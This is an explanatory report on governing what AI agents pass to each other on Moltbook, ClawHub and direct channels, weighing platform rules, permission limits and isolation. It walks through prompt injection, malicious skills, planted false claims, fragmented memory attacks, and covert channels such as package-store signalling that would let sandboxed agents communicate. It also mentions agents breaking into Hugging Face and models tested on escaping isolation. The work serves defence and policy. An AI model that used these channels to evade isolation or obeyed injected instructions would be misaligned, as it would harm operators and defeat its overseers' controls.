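# Governing what AI agents share with each other without human review: platform rules, permission limits and technical isolation

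## How AI agents pass text and code to each other, and what can be controlled

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read, write, run code and act without a person approving each step. Since early 2026, large numbers of agents have also been reading what other agents write. They do this on Moltbook (a social network for agents), in public collections of installable instructions, and over direct connections between programs. Agents often act on these messages without a person checking them first. People who want to govern this traffic disagree about where to intervene. Some would rely on rules that the platforms set and enforce, others on technical barriers that keep agents apart, and many on limits to what each agent may do with what it reads.

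### Why text works differently on an agent

An agent runs in a simple loop, described in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The software around the model assembles a long text, called the context window, and passes it to the model. The model's output may include a request to use a tool, such as running a command, opening a web page or changing a file. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In OpenClaw, the program behind most of the agents on Moltbook, the text includes a file of standing instructions, a description of the agent's persona, notes about its operator (the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent), a file of long-term memories, the conversation so far and tool output.

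A model receives its operator's request and a stranger's forum note reading "delete your files" as parts of the same text, so it may follow the note as if it were an order. Labels can mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give the operator's words more weight, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) judged that the newest models had become better at spotting and refusing malicious instructions but were still a very long way from guaranteed safety.

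Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction, against its operator's wishes. Suppose an operator asks an agent to summarise a forum thread about baking bread. One post contains a recipe and a line saying that any assistant summarising the page should finish with the word "marmalade". If the summary ends in "marmalade", the injection has worked. The person who wrote the post had no access to the agent and needed no flaw in its code. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) defines prompt injection by its malicious uses, as the press usually does, but the mechanism is the same whether the planted instruction is to add a harmless word or to reveal the operator's passwords.

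### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. He renamed it several times (earlier names included Clawdbot and Moltbot) before settling on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. It runs on the operator's own hardware, where it can open and manage files directly and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). OpenAI hired Steinberger in February. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after the software and released version 2.0 at the end of August.

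Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht created Moltbook by installing OpenClaw on a new Mac mini, naming his agent Clawd Clawderberg and describing to it a Reddit-like site where only agents could post directly. The agent wrote the code, and Schlicht has said that he wrote none of it. The site opened on 28 January 2026 and within days claimed 1.5 million agents. On 10 March, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* reports that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division.

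Moltbook is still running. For *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), reporters at the Brazilian magazine Exame collected posts through the site's public interface on 1 October, when Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 of them linked to a verified human. Posts with terms about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4 percent of the sample in the site's early phase to 1.1 percent between June and September, while posts about the engineering of agents rose from 15.7 to 27.6 percent. These shares are rough because the magazine classified posts by keywords in their titles and opening lines. The shift still matters here because another agent can act on advice about how to build and run an agent, but mostly can't act on musings about consciousness.

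### One post, from writer to reader

In Moltbook's first days, an agent posted in the "today I learned" community that it could now control its operator's Android phone remotely. It could wake the phone, open apps, tap and type, and the post linked to a setup guide. Willison, who reproduced the post, found the guide really useful. For a post like that to pass from one agent to another, each agent's operator has to act only at the start.

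The operator sends the agent a link to Moltbook's skill file and asks it to follow the instructions there. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent installs to gain an ability. The January version of Moltbook's skill contained commands to download four files to the operator's machine, register an account, read, post, comment and create new communities. The agent registers with a single call to Moltbook's server and receives an access key and a link. The operator can use the link to claim the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X.

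The skill also contains an entry for the agent to copy into its heartbeat list. A heartbeat is a timer that wakes an agent at intervals to carry out a list of steps. Moltbook's entry tells the agent to fetch the current instruction file from Moltbook's server, follow it, and record the time of the visit. Since the agent fetches the file afresh on every visit, whoever controls the server can change what all these agents attempt next without the operators knowing. Willison warned that operators had better hope the site's owner never turns on them and that nobody breaks in.

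Some accounts say the agents visit Moltbook every four hours and others say every thirty minutes, mostly because the recommended interval changed. The entry that Willison copied on 30 January set it at four hours or more. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files in *Form Without Function* and concluded that the interval changed to thirty minutes on 5 February. Thirty minutes was still the recommended interval when Exame looked in October. OpenClaw also has its own timer, which fires every thirty minutes by default, regardless of Moltbook's interval. In the site's first week, an agent on default settings therefore woke every half hour but visited Moltbook only if four hours had passed since its last visit.

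On each visit the agent works down a checklist of notifications, replies to comments, the feed, votes and perhaps a post of its own. The feed arrives as the output of a tool, which puts the Android post in another agent's context window, alongside its operator's instructions. By default, OpenClaw runs the heartbeat in the same session as the operator's conversation, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the model processes it much like another message from the user. The chat window does not show the heartbeat's prompt or the tool calls, and when the agent concludes that nothing needs attention, the software suppresses its reply as well. An operator who asks the next morning for help with a phone could therefore get an answer that draws on a post he has never seen. Zhang and colleagues tested the OpenClaw version of 24 January. In February developers proposed a fix that removes uneventful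 heartbeats from the session's record, but the researchers think it leaves the larger problem, the shared context, in place.

If the agent decides to post, its model writes a title and text, on the operator's computer or on a server, and the agent sends them to Moltbook with the name of a community. Moltbook may first require the agent to solve a puzzle that is easier for a language model than for a person, a test it introduced in February. Once the post is published, other agents find it during their own heartbeats. So many agents run on timers that at least one is nearly always active. Across 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from January to March, Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a median of 55 seconds between a post and its first comment, which leaves a human moderator little time to act. A fast comment doesn't prove that the post changed what the commenting agent did, though.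 In the same data, 64.6 percent of the links between a comment and its post showed no argumentative connection.

### Other routes

Moltbook is one of many platforms for agents. Zhang and colleagues write that by February 2026 a single directory listed more than fifty active destinations for agents, including forums, microblogs, job markets and dating sites.

Agents can also receive code through skills, which OpenClaw's users share by the thousands on ClawHub, a public registry. A skill can combine advice with scripts that run on the machine of whoever installs it. A security report that Nolan cites found fourteen fake skills uploaded to ClawHub within days. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected computers, and one reached the registry's front page. Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 web addresses from posts and comments on the social network Moltbook, and 48.4 percent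 of them led to ClawHub. Most of the addresses were in comments, in a pattern that looked to the researchers like automated spam.

Agents can also communicate directly instead of through a public page, which may leave nothing for outsiders to read. Google introduced Agent2Agent, an open protocol for direct communication, in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent publishes a short description of what it can do and how to reach it. Agents from different vendors can then find one another, exchange structured messages and divide up tasks.

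Agents can also pass messages through services that weren't built for them. Heartbeats commonly include checks of email, group chats, news feeds and the issue lists of GitHub projects. Any of these can carry a message from one agent to another if the first can write there and the second reads it. A host site is a website that agents use this way uninvited. An unsanctioned channel is any route through which agents exchange messages even though their operators meant them to stay separate.

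### Where each control acts

Platform rules act on the post. They are the terms, posting limits, identity checks and removal decisions that a platform sets and enforces, and moderation is the part that judges content or accounts. Moltbook could refuse the Android guide, delete it, attach a warning or cap how often its author posts. On a platform for agents, a rule can also take a form with no close equivalent on a network for people. The server can enforce the rule, for example by hiding a post until the agent solves the puzzle, or the platform can write it into the files that agents fetch and rely on them to comply. Zerhoudi and colleagues record that in mid-February Moltbook added a line to its skill file forbidding cryptocurrency promotion in the general community. Such a line is more text in the context window and works only to the extent that the model follows it.

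Technical isolation restricts the routes between agents, using barriers in software, hardware or networks meant to stop one agent's output from reaching another agent or outside systems. The most common form is the sandbox, a restricted computing environment. An operator who blocks Moltbook's address, or runs the agent in a sandbox with no internet connection, keeps out the Android guide without having to evaluate it, but also keeps out every useful post.

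Permission limits control which tools, files, accounts and network addresses an agent can use after it has read something. An agent under such limits may be able to read the Android guide but unable to run the commands in it, or may have to ask its operator first. These limits don't control what the agent writes, so in the bread example, an agent that can only write a summary can still end it with "marmalade".

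The three controls also differ in what they cover. Moltbook's rules don't apply on ClawHub, in an email inbox or over Agent2Agent. Isolation blocks only the routes that someone has thought to close. Permission limits apply however the text arrived, but only to agents whose operators have set them.

### Three meanings of "intent cannot be inspected"

Moderation requires judging posts, and the usual objection is that nobody can inspect the intent behind an agent's post. People mean at least three different things by this objection.

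It can be hard to tell what the human behind an agent intended. A scheduled post may come from an operator who chose its subject and slant, or from one who installed the skill and forgot about it. Platformer found that it can be impossible to tell from individual posts whether a bot wrote something or a person "exercised a heavy hand". Several widely shared posts about agents wanting to talk in private appear to have been advertisements for commercial services. Exame had better data but faced the same difficulty. Its reporters identified 651 comments that seemed to include leaked instructions or drafts, some of which opened with a remark that the user wanted a short and genuine comment. The leaks show how the text was produced, but not who wrote the instructions. Regular posting times are also good evidence of automation, but they don't show whose aims a post serves.

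"Intent" can also refer to the agent's own reasoning, meaning whatever in the model's processing led it to write this particular post. Moltbook receives only the post's title, text and community name. The model runs elsewhere, and the record of the session stays with the operator's software. Zhang and colleagues note that operators may never look at this record. It contains messages and tool calls, which may not show what actually caused the model's output.

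The remaining meaning is what a text will cause another agent to do. This can be entirely different from what the writer intended, and it is the meaning for which there is experimental evidence. Zhang and colleagues built a closed replica of Moltbook, seeded it with false claims about software security, financial decisions and academic references, and let OpenClaw agents come across them during heartbeats. The posts contained no commands, but they still misled agents into wrong answers in up to 61 percent of cases in the same session. Routine saving moved the false claims into long-term memory at rates of up to 91 percent, and the claims influenced behaviour in later sessions at rates of up to 76 percent. These figures are the highest across the conditions tested, on one early version of OpenClaw, and they don't measure how often the same thing happens on Moltbook itself. They do show that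 searching posts for hidden commands would miss a good part of the problem.

An agent's memory makes the effect of a post even harder to predict. Two writers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted by Platformer, describe attacks that arrive in fragments. Each fragment looks harmless and is stored in the agent's memory. The fragments combine into working instructions only later, when the agent has the right tool or task. The effect of a post therefore depends partly on things a platform's moderators cannot see, such as what the agent reading it has already stored and which tools the agent's operator has provided.

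## The case for platform rules

A platform can see every post and account on its site, which no single operator can, though it may know little about the agents that read those posts. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injection attacks in the site's first 72 hours, and researchers who found that one malicious actor was behind most of the injections they observed. An operator whose agent read one of those posts had only that post as evidence. Moltbook could see all of them, and could have closed the accounts responsible and removed everything they had posted while leaving the Android guide up.

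People who favour platform rules want to keep posts like that guide, and isolation would stop agents from exchanging them. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares the site to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions alongside their jobs.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare teaching a model to follow its operator's instructions to training a driver. Training helps, but roads also have traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which affect all drivers, however they were trained. They want equivalents for agents, which they call agent infrastructure. These are technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with others. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reaches similar proposals from the law on people who act for others. Employers and clients control such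 people with incentives, supervision and penalties. Kolt thinks these methods work poorly on software that acts too fast to supervise and isn't motivated by money, so he proposes identifiers that show when an agent is involved, logs of what it did, and liability for those who build, deploy and use it.

None of these writers claims that platform rules would be enough. Tran, who writes for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, puts more weight on upstream security controls and on testing many agents together. Still, the writers' arguments suggest that a platform can do a good deal if it knows who is posting, even if it doesn't know their reasons.

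### Rules that don't depend on intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that if liability depends on a guilty state of mind, the use of a program that has none might escape liability. They propose two remedies that the law already uses elsewhere. Courts can presume that a program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they can ignore intention and judge the conduct against a fixed standard, as negligence law does when it compares a driver with a reasonable driver. Under both remedies, the people who design and use the program are responsible for what it does.

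Ayres and Balkin think it is fair to hold programs to a stricter standard than people because the law considers states of mind mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the defendant understood he was putting others in fear. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet because they were unsure what counted as a threat. A program doesn't censor itself in this way, so Ayres and Balkin see little harm in the stricter standard. Their argument is weaker on Moltbook, where an operator may have dictated the post and a strict rule could then silence a person.

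In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals, and set out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. A platform could perhaps apply these factors to an account that reposts the same link after every removal. Judging persistence requires a track record, though, which a new account doesn't have.

Platform rules can address intent, content or conduct. An intent rule forbids a purpose, such as deception. A content rule forbids a kind of text, such as install commands from unknown sources. Conduct rules cover how often an account posts, whether it has a verified identity, whether it states where its material came from, and whether its operator accepts liability. Only an intent rule requires the platform to find out why an agent posted something.

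### One malicious skill under each kind of rule

A post could urge agents to install a calendar skill that also copies the passwords saved in the operator's browser. This example is invented, but Tran reports that researchers have found malware in hundreds of OpenClaw skills, some of which steals saved passwords.

An intent rule might read, "No agent may recommend a skill in order to harm those who install it." To apply it, the platform has to know why an agent recommended a skill, which the post may not reveal. Even with better evidence of intent, the rule wouldn't cover an agent that installed the skill, found the calendar in good order and recommended it in good faith, although its post does the same damage as the attacker's.

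A content rule might read, "No post may tell agents to install a skill that is not on the approved list." To enforce it, the platform needs the post's text, the address it links to and the list. It removes the well-meaning agent's post along with the attacker's. The hard part is then wording the rule. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that 18.4 percent of Moltbook posts contain action-inducing language, so a ban on urging agents to do things would remove all of those, probably including the Android guide. The narrower rule about unlisted skills would leave most of them up. But an attacker can drop the command and write that its calendar trouble ended when it switched to this skill, and a classifier may or may not catch that. The list also has to name specific versions of skills, because approving a whole site such as ClawHub, which has already carried fake skills,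 would let those through.

A conduct rule might read: "An account may link to installable code only if it has a verified operator, the skill carries its publisher's signature, and the account has posted fewer than three such links that day." To enforce it, the platform has to recognise links to code and check an account record, a signature and a counter, but it doesn't have to understand the text around the link. An attacker can comply by verifying an account, signing the skill and posting it once, so this rule alone won't stop the first theft. But once somebody discovers the theft, the platform can use the signature to find and take down every post that carries it, and use the verification record to suspend the operator's other accounts.

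The argument from intent therefore fails against two of the three rules, the content rule and the conduct rule. But applying the content rule means guessing what a text will lead its readers to do, and the conduct rule may catch the harm late, so a platform would probably want both.

### The tools

Rate limits are the simplest tool, and platforms applied them to automated accounts long before Moltbook. *Not all who are bots are evil* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2022) compared the rules for bots on nine platforms, including Wikipedia, Discord and Twitter. Discord set separate limits for bots, and Slack seemed to treat a high rate of requests as a sign of misuse. But a limit on each account does little to restrain an operator who can open many accounts for free. Tran reports that the security firm Wiz got into an exposed Moltbook database and found about 1.5 million agent accounts belonging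 to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. If Moltbook allowed each account ten posts a day, the average operator in that database could still send 880. The limit has to apply to the operator, so the platform must know which accounts each operator runs.

Chan and colleagues call the necessary step identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions, as a licence plate links a car to a driver. The identity needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when someone has a legal claim. Meta seems to have wanted Moltbook partly for this purpose. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes Meta executive Vishal Shah on a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". By Exame's October count, about 7 percent of registered agents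 had such a link, although many of the others may be inactive.

Verification also gives thieves data to steal. The database that Wiz opened held access tokens for those 1.5 million accounts and the email addresses of almost 35,000 operators. Anyone with a valid token could edit an agent's posts or write new ones in its name. Moltbook has since fixed the flaw.

A digital signature avoids part of this risk because the platform never holds the secret. The agent, or the publisher of a skill, keeps a private key and uses it to compute a code from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, would tie each key to a physical chip or smart card, so creating a hundred fake identities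 would require a hundred devices.

Signatures also help with provenance, the record of where a text or a skill came from. A signed skill can still be traced to its origin after a second agent passes it on. Chan and colleagues warn that people can strip identity labels from content, but that matters less on a platform that rejects unsigned skills. A signature can't show that the signer was honest, or that no prompt injection had compromised the signer's agent.

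Deciding who should see an agent's identifier is harder. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that other agents may need to see it so that people can spot risks involving several agents. But Chan and colleagues point out that attackers could also use the identifier to pick targets, for example by learning which sites an agent visits and planting injections there.

The evidence conflicts most on reputation, so it would be unwise to count on agents responding to it. Moltbook has a reputation score, karma, based on other agents' votes. Kolt doubts that reputational penalties deter agents that aren't sensitive to them. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on each community's norms and enforced them. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data run into March, found much less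 of this. In their data, 92.5 percent of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions, and 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a community that matched their own description.

A platform can still use scores to decide whose links to check first, whatever agents care about, as long as the scores aren't manipulated. Eighty-eight accounts under one operator can vote for each other, and Tran mentions injections that could push other people's agents into upvoting posts. Outside certifiers may not solve this problem. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One analysis found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones.

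A platform can take a post down after publishing it, or it can quarantine the post, keeping it unpublished until the platform has finished a check, such as running a linked skill in a sandbox. Agents on Moltbook respond so quickly that removal comes too late for the earliest readers. A delay matters little to most agents, since they will be back in half an hour. But it could do harm if it holds up an urgent warning about a malicious skill, and such a warning may well contain the same name and link as the post it warns about.

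Removing a bad post protects later readers but doesn't delete what earlier readers have saved. A platform for agents, unlike email, can trace those earlier readers, because agents fetch posts with an access key and the server can record which accounts received the bad one. The platform can then write to their operators. Chan and colleagues suggest that sites that also serve people give agents a separate channel. If a worm (a text that gets each agent that reads it to pass it on) were spreading, the site could close that channel and stay open to its human users.

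### What spam control teaches

Email is the precedent for most of these tools. Mail providers can act against spam without establishing the sender's intent. They limit how much a sender can send, check whether a message really comes from the domain it names, score senders on past complaints, divert suspicious messages to a spam folder and block servers that repeatedly send spam. Spam persists, but strangers can still email each other. Social platforms took a similar approach to bots. Seven of the nine that Makhortykh and colleagues studied banned spamming, the most common prohibition, though definitions varied. The study relied on documents, so it shows what platforms demanded of bots but little about enforcement.

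The comparison with spam fails once the message reaches its reader. A spam email usually needs a person to open it, believe it and click. Hardly anyone does, so spammers send enormous numbers of messages, which makes them detectable. An agent can read a post and immediately run the install command in it, with nobody there to find it odd. If enough agents comply, an attacker needs only one post, which won't trigger a rate limit.

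Spam filters also learn from people who report junk. An agent deceived by a post is unlikely to report it and may recommend it to others. A mail provider can remove a message overnight before its recipient reads it, but an agent may have acted on a post by then. For posts that link to code, these differences favour quarantining them before agents can read them over removing them afterwards.

### Sanctions when nobody can find the operator

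The main objection to relying on platform rules is that they bind only those whom someone can identify and sanction. In a paper presented in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan tests five liability doctrines against different kinds of deployment. All five fail when nobody can identify an agent's developer or deployer, because there is no one to hold responsible. Punishing the agent instead would not work, because a fine does not deter it and its operator can register it again under another name or move it to one of the dozens of other agent platforms.

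The usual reply is that platforms can sanction operators. A few days after Meta bought Moltbook, the platform's new terms made users fully responsible for what their agents do, Digital Today reported in March 2026. Seven of the nine platforms studied by Makhortykh and colleagues already held developers accountable for their bots. Kolt warns against making liability depend on how much control a person exercised, since that would reward operators for leaving their agents unsupervised. He would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it.

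Some operators still cannot be found, so Rajagopalan would have the law require an operator who can be. The proposal borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships and drones: registration, verified identity, proof that someone can pay for damage, records over the agent's lifetime and a way to suspend it. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, also proposes registration, with limited liability as the incentive to register. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests making the agent itself a legal "individual" that others can sanction. Rajagopalan objects to proposals of this type that personhood alone provides no assets, no representative and no way to make the agent stop.

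A platform can act without waiting for legislation. If it bars unidentified accounts from linking to code, an operator it can't find can't post the calendar skill there. Exclusion works even if it deters nobody. It also suits the way agents tend to fail, which Kolt thinks is often through incompetence rather than disloyalty. Suspending an agent that keeps recommending malware by mistake stops it from doing so on that platform, even if its behavior doesn't improve.

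Identity checks can harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues mention whistleblowers and people whose safety depends on anonymity, and Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* argues that proof of a person behind each agent will shape who can act and speak online. A platform could ask for identity only when a post links to code, and leave conversation open to anyone. But this rule would let through false claims like those Zhang and colleagues planted.

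## The case for technical isolation

A barrier between writer and reader stops false claims as well as malicious links, along with everything else the writer sends.

People who favour isolation argue that if a platform's operators cannot tell why someone wrote a post or how it will affect the agents that read it, the only dependable control is one that works the same way regardless. For example, a blocked network address stays blocked whether the post's author is honest or a thief.

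### Security teams and laboratories

Isolation is ordinary security advice for OpenClaw. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), published three weeks after Moltbook opened, advises companies to keep the program off normal work computers. Those that need to try it should use a separate physical machine or a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), with accounts created for the agent and no sensitive data. Microsoft assumes that an agent that browses the web and installs skills will eventually process malicious input, so it prioritizes containing the damage and rebuilding afterwards. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* likewise considers OpenClaw safe enough to run only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. Both companies sell security software, and Microsoft recommends a good deal of its own, but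 their main advice (use another machine, or don't run OpenClaw) doesn't require buying any.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about models in training. It tightened its controls after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on models to behave as intended during training, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

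OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI supports isolation but warns against relying on sandboxing alone, and it assesses containment together with monitoring and alignment.

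### The confinement problem

The theory of isolation is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. A program that calculates the customer's tax, for instance, might secretly pass the figures to its owner. Lampson observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer no evidence. He called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. An operator faces the same problem when an agent with access to private files reads a stranger's post telling it to send them on.

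Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can remember the data until its owner next calls it, save the data in a file the owner can read, or send a message. Others are harder to spot. The program can encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. If the system refuses to open a file that another program is using, the program can signal a 1 by holding a file open and a 0 by leaving it closed. The owner's program can then read the signal by trying to open the file. The program can also vary its load on the machine, so that other programs run faster or slower. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for routes that nobody intended for communication, such as this one.

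Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent all this. Lampson dismissed that rule as "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or also confined. For an agent, this rule would cover the mail server, the logging system, the registry it gets skills from and any other agent it talks to.

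Lampson also required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. OpenClaw agents are designed to keep memory files, which breaks this requirement. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* adds that an agent can copy a malicious post into its own heartbeat list, where it becomes a standing instruction. Microsoft's advice to reinstall OpenClaw regularly would clear such an instruction, unless the operator restores a backup that contains it.

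Closing covert channels reduces performance more than closing other channels. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner thought, in a 1975 reply to Lampson, that systems could close the other channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones would slow them unreasonably. Lampson's alternative, which reduces performance less, was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The limit helps more with larger messages. At one bit a minute, a twelve-character password gets out in about an hour and a half, but a 50-kilobyte skill would take nine months.

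### Noninterference

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined isolation without listing channels, by comparing what happens with and without one party's actions.

Let s be a sequence of inputs to a system from everyone who uses it. Let purge_A(s) be the same sequence with all of A's inputs deleted, and let O_B(s) be what B observes after the sequence s. Then A does not interfere with B if

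O_B(s) = O_B(purge_A(s)) for every input sequence s.

If the condition holds, B can't tell whether A did anything. The condition suits the argument for isolation well because it doesn't depend on what A wanted, what A's text meant or how B tends to respond. It covers only A's influence on B, so to keep the two agents fully apart, it must also hold with A and B swapped.

The condition must hold for every sequence of steps, so no number of successful tests can establish it, although one failed test can disprove it. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) sets out a theorem that reduces the task to checking single steps. It's enough to prove that a step by A never changes B's view of the system, that two states which look the same to B still do after any given step is taken in both, and that states which look the same to B give B the same outputs.

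### Two agents and one package store

Suppose an operator runs agents A and B in separate sandboxes. Neither can open the other's files or connect to the other. Both can download software from a package store, a server where they can also publish their own.

In one sequence, A publishes a package called "notes-7" with a message inside, and then B requests "notes-7" and receives the message. With A's input deleted, the store replies "not found" to B's request. B gets different replies in the two cases, so A interferes with B. Both sandboxes worked as designed, but the message went through a service outside them. Goguen and Meseguer describe the same situation with a file. If A can't interfere with B and the file didn't exist at the start, the system must tell B that it doesn't exist, whatever A has done.

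Even if the operator bans publication, agents can still communicate if the store keeps a copy of every package it downloads from the internet and tells each agent whether it already had one. Suppose agent A requests an obscure package and agent B then requests the same one. The store shows B "already stored", whereas it would have shown "newly fetched" if A had not made the request, so B receives one bit of information. If the agents have agreed on a list of eight obscure packages, A can send any of 256 different values by choosing which ones to request, without either agent writing anything. Lampson's trick with the open file works the same way.

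The operator can hide the store's report, but B may notice that stored packages arrive sooner. This breaks the condition only if O_B includes arrival times. In *Proof of Separability*, Rushby (1982) deliberately left out time. His definition compares only the order of changes in what a user sees, so the outputs 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3 count as the same. A system can meet this definition and still leak information through delays.

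Leaving timing aside, the operator can satisfy the condition by giving each agent a private copy of the store, filled in advance from a fixed list. What B receives then depends only on the list and B's own requests. But if the operator later adds a package to both copies because A asked for it, A has influenced B through the operator. The formula won't detect this, because the purge deletes A's request and leaves the operator's update in place. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users may also get information outside the system, but they don't try to model this.

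### Degrees of isolation

The weakest form of isolation runs each agent in its own process, a running program with its own memory. The agents may still share files, accounts and a network connection. A virtual machine also gives each agent its own operating system. The ideal is what Rushby called a separation kernel, a small core program that gives each component a virtual machine indistinguishable from a private computer. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes a practical example, Cloudflare's Moltworker, which runs OpenClaw in a small virtual machine that disappears when the task ends. Moltworker also keeps encrypted storage across restarts, so the agent's saved data can outlive the machine.

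A virtual machine mainly protects the operator's computer. An agent inside one can still read Moltbook, and it can still send email if it has the password to the operator's account. Irregular therefore recommends short-lived sandboxes only together with narrow credentials and approval for sensitive operations. Much of the advice to isolate OpenClaw likewise limits the damage a bad post can do but doesn't stop agents from exchanging posts.

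Network blocks restrict the exchange. Microsoft recommends limiting an agent's outgoing connections to known destinations that the business needs, and blocking risky sources of outside content unless there is good reason to allow them. OpenAI cuts its whole training cluster off from the internet. But a block like this wouldn't have stopped A and B, because the package store would have been one of the permitted destinations.

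An operator can also let information flow in only one direction. Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users invisible if it can observe others without affecting what they see. An invisible agent could read Moltbook without affecting anyone there. This would protect other agents from it and keep its operator's secrets from them, but it could still be exposed to a prompt injection. An agent that posts without reading can mislead others on the network, though they can't mislead it. One-way reading is hard to arrange because requests also send information out. For example, an agent can leak a password by fetching a web address that contains it. To prevent this, the operator would have to deliver a copy of the feed without the agent requesting it.

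The strictest form of technical isolation removes shared services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service can't open a path to the internet by itself. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that by October the company had moved to offline environments for training and evaluation, with several layers of isolation around them. Each removal helps only if no other shared service remains, so giving two agents private package stores achieves little if both can log in to the same mailbox.

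### Choosing how much gets through

Fully isolated agents could not receive the Android guide or a warning about a malicious skill. People sympathetic to isolation concede this. Rushby wrote in 1982 that most real systems must allow some communication between their users. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues wrote in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless".

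Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, study markets in which agents trade with one another. They treat a market's permeability, meaning how much it and the outside world can affect each other, as something people can design. Their warning example is the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse usually blamed on automated trading. If agents traded in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, they could deal with one another at full speed while the controls slowed the spread of a crash. The researchers also suggest dividing agent markets into partly isolated sections. They expect the right degree of permeability to vary by sector, with testing in a sealed environment first where the risks are high.

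The same approach could work for text. Agents might post freely to one another inside a boundary, with tighter control over what enters and leaves. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that how permeable the boundary is depends on many people's choices, so no single actor controls it. An operator who disconnects forty agents from Moltbook protects those forty, but the site remains just as open to other operators' agents.

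### Isolation around groups

Those forty agents can still share notes and skills with each other because the boundary is around the group instead of each agent. This is the usual reply to the objection that isolation destroys the network. Goguen and Meseguer wrote their definition for groups from the start. A group counts as isolated if its members and outsiders cannot affect each other. A bad post on Moltbook then reaches none of the forty, and a bad note from one of them reaches at most the other thirty-nine. The boundary lasts only as long as no agent belongs to two groups, because an agent in both can carry text between them.

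Most groups will want something from outside, so they need a gate. Goguen and Meseguer's definition also covers this case. Two groups communicate only through a named set of commands if deleting everything else one group did would leave the other's view unchanged. Rushby gives the example of a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. Its two sides are connected only by the encryption unit, which the body of each message must go through, and a separate bypass for the header, which the network needs to read.

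A gate that passes on other agents' messages complicates the formula. Suppose A writes a note, the gate releases it and B reads it. The purge deletes A's note, so the gate has nothing to release and B sees something different. The simple definition counts this as a violation even though everyone followed the rules. Rushby writes that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to fix this was incorrect, and credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory treatment. Their version lets A's action affect B only if the gate acts in between, which permits the released note but still counts a note that reaches B by any other route as a violation.

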